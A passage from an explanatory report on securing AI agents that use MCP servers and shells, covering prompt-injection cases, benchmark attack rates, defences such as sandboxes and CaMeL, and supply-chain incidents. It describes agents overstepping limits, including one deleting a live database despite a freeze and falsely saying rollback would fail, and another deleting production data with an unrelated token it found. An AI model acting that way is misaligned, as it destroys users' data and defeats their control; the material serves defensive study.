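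The protocol worked normally here too. The client trusted the server to describe its own tools, and the application showed the user a short name instead of the full description. According to Padilla, the underlying weakness is that agents read tool descriptions "as trusted context" before they write the arguments for a call. Agents have to rely on a description to some extent, because they learn what the tool does from it.

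A poisoned tool can cause harm even if the model never calls it. The host puts the tool descriptions from all connected servers into the same context window, so a description from a weather server can contain an instruction to copy every outgoing email to another address. If the model follows it, it will use a legitimate mail server's tool to send the copies.

*MCPTox*, a 2025 benchmark by Wang, Gao and colleagues, tested 20 models on 1,312 malicious cases built around 353 real tools. The most susceptible, OpenAI's o1-mini, carried out the attack in 72.8% of cases. More capable models were often easier to exploit, apparently because they were better at following instructions. No model refused more than 3% of the time. Developers have since trained newer models to resist injected instructions, so the result is better evidence of how the attack works than of how often it succeeds today.

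A user can reduce this risk by connecting only servers whose operators they trust. That doesn't help with the Pacman issue, which came through a legitimate server.

### Does the choice of interface matter?

`gh issue view` prints the same issue text that GitHub's MCP server returns, so switching between them does not remove an attacker's words. The interfaces differ in what other text reaches the model and in what a misled agent can do next.

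The additional text is mainly tool descriptions with MCP, while with the command line it is whatever the agent finds in its folder, such as instruction files, code comments and the project's README. An agent installing a project is supposed to follow the README, so an attacker only has to add a step to it. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports tests in which such added instructions led agents to send sensitive data to outside servers in up to 85% of cases.

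Even an agent looking for security problems can be misled this way. In 2026, the AI Now Institute built an attack that only required a user to have an agent review a third-party library's code, a use that AI companies advertise for their models. Text spread across the library's files led the agent to run the attacker's code.

A misled agent with a shell can normally read any file its user can and contact any address on the internet, so it often has all of Willison's ingredients from the start. An agent that has only GitHub's MCP server is limited to that server's tools. This limit offers less protection as the user connects more servers, because one may supply the private data and another a way to send it out.

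The same thing happens when an agent has several tools of its own. Willison describes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's coding application. A web page that looked like a technical guide contained hidden text. The agent read the text, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out by visiting the attacker's site in a browser the agent controlled.

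MCP calls are easier to check than shell commands. A rule that allows only one repository per session can compare the `repo` field of each call. In a shell, the agent can reach a repository in many ways, including `gh`, `git` and any script it writes, so a rule that examines the text of commands will miss some of them. A shell therefore needs a sandbox, which limits what commands can reach however the agent writes them.

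The July 2026 revision of MCP also put the handles that replaced sessions into the model's context window. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that text injected into a support ticket could get an agent to reveal a handle. The title is accurate only for servers that accept a handle as proof of permission, which the specification advises against.

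On balance, an agent with no shell and a few trusted MCP servers is less exposed than one with an unrestricted shell. Many coding agents have both a shell and MCP servers, so they have the weaknesses of both.

### How often attacks succeed

Measured attack success rates range from under 5% to over 90%, largely because the tests differ in how hard the attacker tries and how many attempts count as one attack.

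In August 2025, Anthropic tested its browser extension for Claude on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases without the new safety measures and in 11.2% with them. One successful attack was an email claiming that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons. Before the new measures, the agent deleted them without asking for confirmation.

A large public competition the same year gave attackers more freedom. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues report that participants submitted 1.8 million attacks against 22 agents, and more than 60,000 of them, about 3%, succeeded. When the researchers turned the best attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models, nearly all the models carried out most of the forbidden behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts.

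The number of attempts is therefore crucial. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report published with the model in November 2025, gives results from a benchmark of strong attacks run by the security company Gray Swan. The table compares these results with what would happen if each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success.

| Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded | Expected with independent attempts |
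|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The measured rate rises more slowly than the calculated rate, which suggests that the model resisted some attacks consistently. But an attacker with 100 attempts still succeeded more often than not. An attacker may get many attempts with little effort by filing several issues or sending the same email to thousands of people whose agents read their mail.

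These figures are a year old, and models have improved in other ways since then, so the latest ones are probably harder to fool. But Forever Security's result with Codex shows that attacks could still succeed much more often in October 2026 when the text arrived in a file whose instructions the agent was designed to follow. Published rates also depend on which attacks were tested, so a low rate on a fixed list of known attacks is weak evidence that an agent would resist a new one.

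### Training and filters

Developers train models on examples of injected text and reward them for carrying on with the user's task. This makes attacks less likely to succeed without changing how the agent works. It can also make the model too suspicious, so that it ignores a legitimate request in an issue or stops to ask about an ordinary installation step.

Filters add a second check by using a smaller model or a set of rules to scan incoming text for suspicious instructions, or outgoing calls for private data. A filter that is too lax lets attacks through, but one that is too strict blocks legitimate work. For example, it might block issues that quote real attacks when the user maintains security software. Invariant Labs says that many off-the-shelf detectors failed to catch the attack in the Pacman issue.

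Willison is "deeply suspicious" of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, because in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". An attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through. The criticism is fair if the filter is the only protection. But a filter that stops most crude attacks is still worth having for a user whose agent reads a few hundred emails a day.

The strongest evidence against relying on filters comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. They tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Earlier tests, which mostly used fixed attacks, had found attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and revised them after every failure, they got past most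 of the twelve more than 90% of the time. Real attackers may have less time or information, but a defence that works only against people who don't know about it offers weak protection in a popular product.

### Designs that restrict what untrusted text can do

Developers can instead assume that some injected text will fool the model, and limit the consequences. The simplest way is to remove one of Willison's ingredients. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, from October 2025, recommends that an agent working without supervision be able to do at most two of three things in one session: read untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally.

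An agent that fixes public issues with an access token for one public repository satisfies this rule, because it has no private data to leak. But the rule protects less well against sabotage than against data theft, because the agent still reads a stranger's text and changes code, so the stranger may influence the code.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, describes several stricter designs. In one, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results. A support assistant could open the right settings page for a customer this way, but it couldn't read an issue and fix it. In another, the model makes its whole plan before it reads any untrusted text. The text can then affect the content of a step, such as the wording of a summary, but can't add new steps.

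CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), develops the second idea into a complete system. Suppose octocat asks for a summary of issue 1347 to be sent to a colleague, Ana. CaMeL uses two models and an interpreter, the program that executes the plan:

1. A privileged model reads octocat's request, but not the issue, and writes a short program for the task.
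2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the issue.
3. A quarantined model, which can't call any tools, reads the issue and writes the summary.
4. The interpreter records where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares those records with a security policy, and blocks the call or asks octocat if the policy doesn't allow it.

The program might look like this:

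```python
issue = get_issue("octocat/Hello-World", 1347)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this issue", issue.body)
send_email(to=contacts["Ana"], body=summary)
```

If the issue contains an instruction to send octocat's private files to a stranger, the privileged model never receives it. The instruction may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can only return a bad summary. The recipient comes from octocat's request and contact list. If a different task took the recipient from the issue, the interpreter would have the address marked as coming from a stranger and could refuse to send anything private to it. This partly solves the confused-deputy problem, because each tool call now carries a record of whose data shaped it.

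The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, with 629 attack cases. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence, and used nearly three times as many tokens. For a bank or a hospital, the added security may be worth the lower completion rate and the extra tokens.

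The guarantee covers which actions the agent takes and where data goes, not whether the text it produces is true. An issue containing injected text can still make the summary misleading. Somebody also has to write the security policies, and if the policies are so strict that the interpreter constantly prompts users for permission, users may start approving everything.

This design suits coding less well than office tasks. To fix an issue, the agent has to read the stranger's report, examine the files it mentions, run tests and use the results to decide what to do next. A plan written in advance can't cover all of that. CaMeL's interpreter could confine the changes to one branch of one repository, but the stranger's text would still influence the code, so a maintainer has to review the pull request before merging it.

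Willison adds that designs like CaMeL are for people who build agents and don't help users who assemble their own set of tools. Willison advises those users to avoid combining the three ingredients. That is safe, but it rules out many of the agents people want, such as one that reads their mail, checks their calendar and writes back.

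## Can the MCP servers and command-line packages themselves be trusted?

Prompt injection lets an attacker use a legitimate tool against its user. The tool itself may also be unsafe, and most users know nothing about the people who wrote the MCP servers and command-line packages they install.

An honest developer can make a programming mistake that lets an attacker in. Depending on where the program runs, the mistake exposes the credentials on the user's computer, those of the company operating the server, or data belonging to the server's other customers. An operator can also put a server on the internet without requiring a login, so any visitor can use the credentials stored in it. A package can also be malicious from the start or turn malicious in an update. It can then reach everything the user's account can, including any access tokens the user gave it.

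### Servers that anyone can use

An MCP server for a customer database usually holds the database password itself, so agents can query the database without having the password. If the server doesn't check who is calling, anyone who can connect to it can do the same. Zhou and colleagues found such a server in their survey. A company had intended it for internal use but left out authentication, so anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

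About 40% of the servers in that survey required no credential. But most of the open servers that the researchers examined at random were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so the share of servers that leak something valuable is probably far below 40%.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla also tested what the servers' tools would do. In July 2026, Padilla collected candidate addresses from eleven sources, including package registries, code hosts, public web certificate logs and search engines for internet-connected machines. A program sent each address MCP's opening handshake and kept those that answered correctly. Four rounds over ten days confirmed 640 servers, and the largest round covered 4,110 candidates. A second program tested 414 of the servers, partly by reading their tool descriptions and partly by calling their tools with unusual inputs.

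Padilla found that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth. The paper wrongly calls these servers unauthenticated, since a server without OAuth may still require an API key or a fixed access token. Only one round separately counted the servers that let anyone call their tools without a credential, and it found 106 out of 464, or 23%. The sample also leans towards open servers, because any server that answered the handshake with an authentication error was dropped before the tests, and those servers are the most likely to have a proper login.

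The scan also found that servers with no authentication exposed 687 tools whose names or descriptions indicated that they run shell commands. A stranger who finds one may be able to run programs on the operator's machine and read the credentials there. Padilla sent these tools only harmless probes, so it isn't clear how many run in a throwaway container with little worth stealing.

Padilla checked 68 flaws by hand and reported them to the developers. Of these, 19 were public when the paper appeared. One document-search server passed search text into a database query without checking it, and its developer has since fixed the flaw. Another server would fetch any address a caller gave it, apparently including the internal address where a cloud provider hands credentials to its own machines. The evidence was a delay of 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3, which suggests the server tried to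 reach the address but doesn't show that it got an answer. Padilla did not retrieve any credentials, and the developer restricted the tool to approved sites.

The 68 flaws are better evidence than the paper's larger counts for each type of flaw, which rely on signals such as response times and have no published error rate. Padilla worked alone, so nobody else has checked the verdicts. The scan also couldn't reach local servers, which Padilla thinks may be the majority.

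Many of these servers look like experiments. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 had disappeared three days later. But only 9 of the 41 with the most serious rating had gone, so the dangerous ones tended to stay online. Padilla blames the defaults. The protocol began with local servers, and the standard starter kit still produces a network server with no login. Hosting platforms immediately give that server a public address. The databases Redis and Elasticsearch once had the same problem. Padilla recommends turning authentication on by default.

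### Ordinary mistakes in the code

In *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a program to search the source code of 9,403 MCP servers for misused cryptography, such as outdated ciphers or keys written into the code. Only 720 servers contained any cryptographic code, and 19.7% of those (about 142 servers, or 1.5% of the whole collection) misused it.

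Some of the mistakes were serious. Several developers had left their API keys for language models in code that anyone could download, so strangers could run up charges on the developers' accounts. One server built its login tokens with MD5, an outdated hash function, which attackers could exploit to get past the checks on a software release system.

Unlike ordinary programs, agents can combine tools in unsafe ways that no programmer planned. For example, a server may offer one tool that turns a password into an encryption key by cutting it to length, and another that encrypts a file with whatever key it receives. Neither tool looks alarming alone, but a model asked to "encrypt this file with my password" may use one after the other and produce weak encryption. Yan and colleagues tried to detect such combinations, but finding a possible combination doesn't prove that any agent has used it.

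### How mcp-remote let a server attack its client

Early MCP applications could connect only to local servers. The popular package `mcp-remote` solved this by running on the user's computer as a local server and passing messages to a remote one. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes a flaw that let a malicious remote server run programs on the user's machine.

The flaw was in the login step. A remote server sends the client the address of its login page, and `mcp-remote` opened that address without checking that it was an ordinary web address. A malicious server could send an address written to make the operating system run a command. On Windows, the attacker fully controlled the command, while on macOS and Linux JFrog demonstrated only a more limited form of the attack. An attacker on the same local network could also exploit the flaw if the user had connected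 to a legitimate server without encryption.

The flaw in mcp-remote put the user's credentials at risk, including those for services unrelated to MCP. The package had more than 437,000 downloads, according to BeyondMachines. Its maintainer fixed the flaw promptly in version 0.1.16. MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), the official record of the flaw, listed no known exploitation on the day of disclosure. Many applications can now connect to remote servers without the package.

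### How Asana's server mixed up its customers

Asana, the project management software company, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it found a bug that could have shown one company's data to MCP users at another. Asana told customers that no hacker was involved (UpGuard, 2025). A user with a valid login could have received another company's tasks or projects in reply to an ordinary request.

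The bug affected about 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). It may have made their task details, comments and uploaded files visible, though UpGuard found no indication that anyone had looked at them. UpGuard doesn't explain the bug, and Asana offered its detailed account only on request.

Asana took the server offline, fixed the code and notified customers on 16 June. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) shows the server running again the next day. Each customer had to reconnect manually, and Asana asked users to delete any data that wasn't theirs. Customers didn't have to replace their access tokens, because the bug hadn't exposed any.

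### The package that copied its users' emails

In September 2025, the security company Koi found that `postmark-mcp`, an MCP server for sending email, was secretly copying every message to its developer. Koi called it the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. The package was on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, and used the name of Postmark, an email delivery service that had nothing to do with it.

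According to Postmark, the impostor built trust over 15 versions before adding the malicious code in version 1.0.16. Koi found that the developer had copied the code of Postmark's genuine server from GitHub and added one line that blind-copied each email to an extra address. Because the agent called the tool correctly and the email arrived, neither the model nor the user had any reason to suspect a problem.

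Users had authorized the package to send mail, so the attacker didn't need to steal a credential first. The package sent their emails as expected but added one extra recipient. The copied emails could contain credentials, such as password-reset links, so Postmark advised users to replace any credentials they had sent by email in that period.

Nobody knows how many emails the attacker received. Koi estimates 3,000 to 15,000 a day, based on 1,500 downloads a week and guesses about how many people used the package and how much mail they sent. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts the package's total downloads at about 1,643. If that is right, the package can't have had 1,500 downloads a week for long, and Koi's estimate is probably too high.

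The developer deleted the package from npm after being contacted by Koi. This stopped new installations, but copies already on users' machines kept forwarding mail until someone removed them.

### Nx and the AI tools on victims' machines

Command-line packages come from the same registries and have the same weakness. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a JavaScript build tool downloaded millions of times a week. Unlike `postmark-mcp`, this was the genuine package. The attackers had exploited a mistake in the project's automated GitHub workflows to steal the access token its maintainers used for publishing.

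The malicious code ran as soon as a developer or an automated system installed the package. It collected passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and it obtained the victim's GitHub token by running `gh auth token`, which any agent with a shell can also run. It then uploaded what it found to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account, where other criminals could read it too.

The malware also checked whether the victim had installed a command-line agent: Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI or Amazon Q. It started any it found with permission prompts turned off and told them to search the disk for valuable files. The attackers didn't have to supply a model or an API key, because the victim had already logged in. The theft didn't depend on the agents, since a conventional script could have found many of the same files. But a written request can describe what to look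 for more loosely than a script can, and security software may not flag a coding agent for reading a lot of files.

npm removed the malicious versions within hours, and GitHub took down the public repositories. Victims still had to replace every credential the malware could have read.

### Is a configured command a vulnerability?

To use a local MCP server, the user adds an entry to the host's settings:

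```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "code-host": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["some-mcp-server@1.4.2"]
    }
  }
}
```

When the host starts, it runs this command, which downloads the package from npm if necessary and launches it with the user's privileges. The host would run any other command in its place in the same way.

In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a "critical, systemic vulnerability" in MCP's official software kits. OX listed ten products in which an attacker could control the command, and it ran commands on six live platforms. It also found critical flaws in LangFlow, IBM's program for building agents. Some of the products had a web form that let visitors add a server without logging in. In Windsurf, a coding application, injected text could add one without the user doing anything. OX wants the kits to accept only approved commands,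 or to launch only servers described in a manifest.

According to OX, Anthropic declined to change the design and called the behaviour "expected", leaving developers to check their own inputs. The maintainers take the same position in Model Context Protocol's security policy, which notes that a malicious local server can run any code "by virtue of being run". The policy adds that the local connection "is not a sandbox". Notes from a maintainers' meeting on 31 March, quoted by the security company Cantina, are blunter: "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution." (STDIO is short for the standard input and output that local servers use.)

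The maintainers are right that this function is meant to launch a program. If octocat types the command into the settings, nobody gains any new power. Cantina's analysis shows that an attack also needs a way for untrusted input to reach the settings, which the application's developer usually creates. Cursor, another coding application, had such a gap, because injected text could get its agent to add a new server to the settings file. Cursor closed it by requiring approval before the agent changes such files.

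ARMO, which sells security software, points out that other developer tools work this way. Jupyter, which is popular with data scientists, has launched commands from its settings files since about 2015. Editors such as VS Code can run a command from a project's settings when the user opens the folder, which ARMO considers worse than MCP's behaviour. The comparison shows that MCP's design is normal, but it doesn't show whether the design is safe.

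OX's figures also overstate the exposure. The 150 million downloads it counts include software that never lets outsiders change the settings. The code that launches the command is in the client part of the kits, so OX's count of up to 200,000 vulnerable instances means little unless we know how many of them accept settings from outsiders.

One of OX's proposed fixes, an approved list of programs, would give limited protection because the list would have to include `npx` and `python`, which run whatever package or script they receive. OX's table includes Upsonic, a product whose approved list an attacker could bypass through the arguments to `npx`. Launching only known servers from a catalogue would be stronger, and Cantina recommends it for companies, but it would hinder developers who write their own servers.

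Still, when so many products make the same mistake, telling each developer to be careful isn't enough. MCP's guidance already requires applications with one-click installation to show the exact command, warn that it is dangerous and get the user's approval. The kits could make these steps the easiest option for developers. OX has found a dangerous design and a pattern of flaws in the products built on it, but a function that works as documented shouldn't be called a "vulnerability in the protocol".

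### Is either route safer?

A local MCP server and a command-line tool are both programs from a registry that run under the user's account, so a malicious version of either can do the same damage. GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, is safer than an unknown developer's MCP server for GitHub because GitHub publishes it and many people use it. GitHub also publishes its own MCP server, so who publishes a program matters more than whether it is a command-line tool or an MCP server.

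The command line avoids one risk of running a network server, which is leaving it open to strangers. `gh` doesn't wait for connections from the internet, so nobody can find it with a scan and use it without a login.

On the other hand, an agent with a shell can install packages while it works, often without the user noticing which ones. The agent in the Downloads folder, described in the previous section, tried to install a malicious package this way. An agent limited to a fixed set of MCP tools normally can't install packages.

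Using a remote MCP server removes the most direct way for a malicious package to reach the user's files, but the server's operator can still misuse the access the user granted. A flaw in client-side software, such as the one in `mcp-remote`, can also give a remote server control of the user's computer.

### What the safeguards miss

Registries can check packages before listing them, but many don't check much. OX submitted a malicious test entry to eleven MCP registries, and nine accepted it. OX recommends verified sources such as GitHub's MCP Registry. Even a strict review before listing would have passed the early versions of `postmark-mcp`, which were not malicious. Databases of known malicious packages help after someone has found the problem. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the database entry for `postmark-mcp`, appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious version.

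A digital signature shows that a package came from a particular publisher and that nobody has altered it since. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists missing integrity checks among its main categories of threat. But a signature doesn't reveal the publisher's intentions, and the developer of `postmark-mcp` could have signed every version. A signature also may not help if attackers take over the system that signs releases. A stronger form of signing records which source code and build system produced the package. This record can expose a release made with a stolen publishing token, as in the Nx case, if the user's software refuses packages without one. According to Model Context Protocol, the project's Security Interest Group is still working on how an MCP server should prove its identity.

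Pinning a version means naming it exactly, as with `@1.4.2` in the settings above, so that the host doesn't fetch a newer one. Pinning `postmark-mcp` to 1.0.15 would have kept out the malicious line, but pinning `mcp-remote` to 0.1.15 would have kept a critical flaw in place until the user changed the number. The packages that a pinned package depends on may still change unless the developer records their versions too.

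A short delay before installing routine updates is a reasonable compromise. Waiting a week avoids attacks like the one on Nx, where the malicious versions were available for only hours, but it would not have been quite long enough to avoid the malicious version of `postmark-mcp`. Urgent security fixes need an exception, and somebody has to watch for them.

HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* uses the term rug pull for a remote server that maliciously changes its tools after the user has approved them. A client can guard against this by saving each tool's description and asking the user again if the text changes. This catches new hidden instructions in a description, but not changes to the tool's code. According to Koi, the extra email recipient was the only change in version 1.0.16, so comparing descriptions would not have caught it. Honest developers also reword descriptions,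 so some warnings will be false alarms.

A server run by the service itself is the best of these options, where one exists. Asana already holds its customers' projects, so a customer who connects to Asana's server doesn't have to trust another company with them. The June 2025 bug shows that the service can still make mistakes, and the customer can't inspect the code or stay on an older version. Asana says its newer server accepts only applications registered in advance. This lets a company control which applications reach its data, but wouldn't prevent a server from sending data to the wrong customer.

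The user also has to find the right server. Postmark's genuine server was on GitHub, and the fake one was on npm under the same name. Postmark now tells customers to avoid any package that its documentation doesn't list.

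## What limits the harm an agent can do with valid access?

An agent can destroy data without an attacker, a malicious package or a flaw in the service. It sends a request with a valid access token, and the service carries it out. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker, though Cyera sells security software for agents and has an interest in reporting a high number.

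Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways an agent can do harm with valid access. An overeager agent understands the task but takes a step the user would not have approved, such as using a credential it found. An agent can also make an honest mistake about what a command will affect, such as assuming a shared branch is its own.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a platform where an agent builds an app from the user's description. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

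The agent could do this because it had direct access to the production database, the one the live app uses. SaaStr says Lemkin's team never imagined the preview and the live app would share a database. Lemkin had also told the agent eleven times, in capitals, not to change anything, but Replit had no mode that would enforce this freeze.

Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had said that a rollback wouldn't work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced better rollback and a planning-only mode. The company also began separating development and production databases automatically, "to prevent this categorically", Masad wrote in a post quoted by The Stack. The agent's sessions now connect to the development database. According to Replit, the agent reads production data through a replica, a read-only copy, so it can look up why a customer's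 order failed but can't delete the order.

PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. Its founder tells the story in Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on Railway, a cloud platform:

1. The agent had a routine task in the staging environment, a separate set-up for testing.
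2. A credential there didn't match, and the agent chose to fix this by deleting a storage volume.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove domain names.
4. It sent one request to Railway's API, which immediately deleted the volume that held the production database.

The access token covered everything in the account. Crane complains that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it has no limits. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, some for a single project or environment, but concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to the staging environment should have caused Railway to refuse the request. Still, Crane has a point, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists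 limit where a program can act but not which operations it can use. A token created to manage domain names could still delete a volume in its own project.

Railway held deleted volumes for 48 hours only if they were deleted through its dashboard, not its API. A Railway employee explained this in *Postgress volume lost* after another customer lost a volume on 13 April. PocketOS's backups seemed to have been deleted with its volume, so it restored a three-month-old copy and spent the weekend helping its customers rebuild bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the full database. It has since added the 48-hour delay to API deletions, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), and now delays the deletion of backups too.

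The agents' permissions explain what happened better than the dramatic apologies both agents wrote when their users asked. A model composes such an explanation afterwards from the conversation, so it is poor evidence of the cause. In both cases, written rules prohibited what the agent did, but nothing else prevented it. Crane concludes that such rules are advisory, and that the services and their access tokens must enforce the limits.

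In a third, less certain case, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season of *The Challenge*, a Swedish reality show, in October 2026, weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* adds that the premiere has moved and that "hundreds of days" of work are gone. If the reports are right, much the same barriers were missing as at Replit and PocketOS.

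### What the service can do

Restrictions enforced by the service are the most dependable, because they apply whatever the agent intends and whichever interface it uses. The simplest is a read-only access token. GitHub's MCP server also has a read-only mode, but only about 17% of its users turn it on, according to Model Context Protocol.

Giving an agent a narrow token does little to limit harm if the agent can also read a broader one. At PocketOS, the agent used a token that nobody there had given it. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes an agent that hit a login error and began searching settings files for other credentials. A user should therefore assume that an agent may find and try any credential it can read.

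Separate test environments protect production data only if their credentials are separate too. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the token worked in both.

Delayed deletion makes deleted data recoverable if somebody notices in time. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour delay would have run out on Sunday afternoon, before many offices reopen. The delay also doesn't stop an agent from overwriting records or sending a thousand emails. Backups help with overwritten records, but only if the agent's token doesn't give access to them.

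Railway can also stage changes, collecting them in a list and applying none until the user confirms. In May 2026 a customer reported that Railway's own agent had erased a production database. According to the reply in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto), the deletion had only been proposed, and the list showed it as discarded.

For shops and cloud services, the equivalent is a spending limit, which should cap the total as well as each purchase. An agent limited to $20 per order can still spend $1,000 on 50 orders, but a daily limit of $50 would block its third $20 order. The shop or card issuer has to apply the limit, because an agent can misread a budget just as it can misread a freeze. A service can also ask the user for confirmation first, through MCP's Multi Round-Trip Requests.

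### Sandboxes

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a sandbox around an agent needs both network isolation and file isolation. Network isolation sends all traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox, which connects only to approved addresses. Without it, an agent could send out any private file it can read. File isolation confines the agent's changes to certain folders. Otherwise, the agent could change files outside those folders and use them to escape the network limits.

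Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside the project folder, and blocks the network by default. The operating system enforces these limits on every program the agent starts. Because the agent can work within them without asking, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, according to *How we contain Claude across products* from Anthropic.

These settings alone might not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. An agent allowed to read any file could still have found the token. The network block would have stopped the deletion request unless the user had approved Railway's address for the staging task.

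Anthropic ran into this problem with its product Claude Cowork, which runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The network rules allowed traffic to Anthropic's API, which the product needs. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could give the agent instructions and an attacker's API key, which the agent then used to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the API's address was on its approved list. Anthropic now says that approving an address grants access to every function available there. Its new proxy rejects requests that carry any credential other than the session's own.

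Credentials are safest outside the sandbox. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, `git` inside the sandbox holds only a limited credential for a proxy. The proxy attaches the real GitHub token only after running checks, such as whether the agent is pushing to the right branch.

Isolation requires someone to configure access for each new tool. Companies also found that the virtual machine that contained Claude Cowork kept their security software from monitoring what the agent was doing.

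### Allowlists and gateways

An allowlist is a list of commands an agent may run without asking. A user might allow `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests. But a file in the project defines what `npm test` does, and the agent can usually edit that file, so this rule can also let it run other commands without asking.

Many users write much broader rules. In June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had created an allow-rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company puts rules allowing every command at 5%, and rules allowing an interpreter such as Python, which in practice permit nearly as much, at another 43%.

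A gateway that checks MCP tool calls has an easier job. Suppose an agent wants to delete a branch called `release`. As an MCP call, the deletion might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_branch",
  "arguments": {
    "owner": "octocat", "repo": "Hello-World",
    "branch": "release"
  }
}
```

The gateway can refuse every call to `delete_branch`, or allow the call only if `branch` begins with `fix-`. In a shell, each of these commands can delete the same branch:

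```
git push origin --delete release
git push origin :release
gh api -X DELETE repos/octocat/Hello-World/git/refs/heads/release
python3 cleanup.py
```

A rule that matches the word "delete" misses the second command, which differs from an ordinary push by one colon. No rule can determine what the fourth command does without checking the contents of `cleanup.py`. Even that may not be enough, because the script may build its request from pieces or download more code.

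MCP calls are easier to check only if the tools are narrow. The single `api_call` tool that did well in the ServiceNow comparison accepts any request, which makes an agent more capable but forces a gateway to inspect the request inside each call. An agent can also call a predefined tool on the wrong database, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that an agent can't "go rogue" with Railway's MCP server because the tools are predefined.

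### Tool annotations

A gateway or client must also identify dangerous tools. MCP servers can indicate which tools are dangerous with four true-or-false annotations.

| Annotation | What "true" means | Default | What a client might do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may delete or overwrite something | true | Show a warning first |
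| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | false | Retry after a lost connection |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | true | Treat the result as untrusted text |

By default, a client should assume that an unlabeled tool may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside parties. Clients differ in how strictly they follow this rule.

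Annotations are only hints, and clients must distrust them unless they trust the server, because a malicious server can label a tool read-only and have it delete files. Justin Spahr-Summers, MCP's co-creator, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it can't trust. A company can rely on the labels of a server it runs itself, but not on those of a package somebody found online. A client that wrongly treats a tool as read-only may lose the user's data, which is worse than the unnecessary prompt the user sees when a client wrongly treats a tool as destructive.

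Annotations also describe one tool at a time, but the risk of data theft depends on the combination of tools an agent has. According to Model Context Protocol, an interest group of MCP developers is considering six proposals for changes and whether tool results should carry labels too.

Software can also try to sort tools automatically. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built an MCP proxy in which a language model reads each tool's description and assigns labels such as "deletes" or "spends money". The proxy then applies the user's rules to those labels. In a test with 120 tools, many of them deliberately ambiguous or high-stakes, it failed to block 14% of the tools a rule should have blocked, and blocked 4% that it should have let through. None of the descriptions was intentionally misleading, so a malicious server would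 probably get past the proxy more often.

### Do people read approval prompts?

Requiring approval for individual actions involves the person who knows what the task is for and leaves someone responsible for the result. Octocat may know whether the `release` branch is abandoned or a customer depends on it, while a gateway has only the branch's name.

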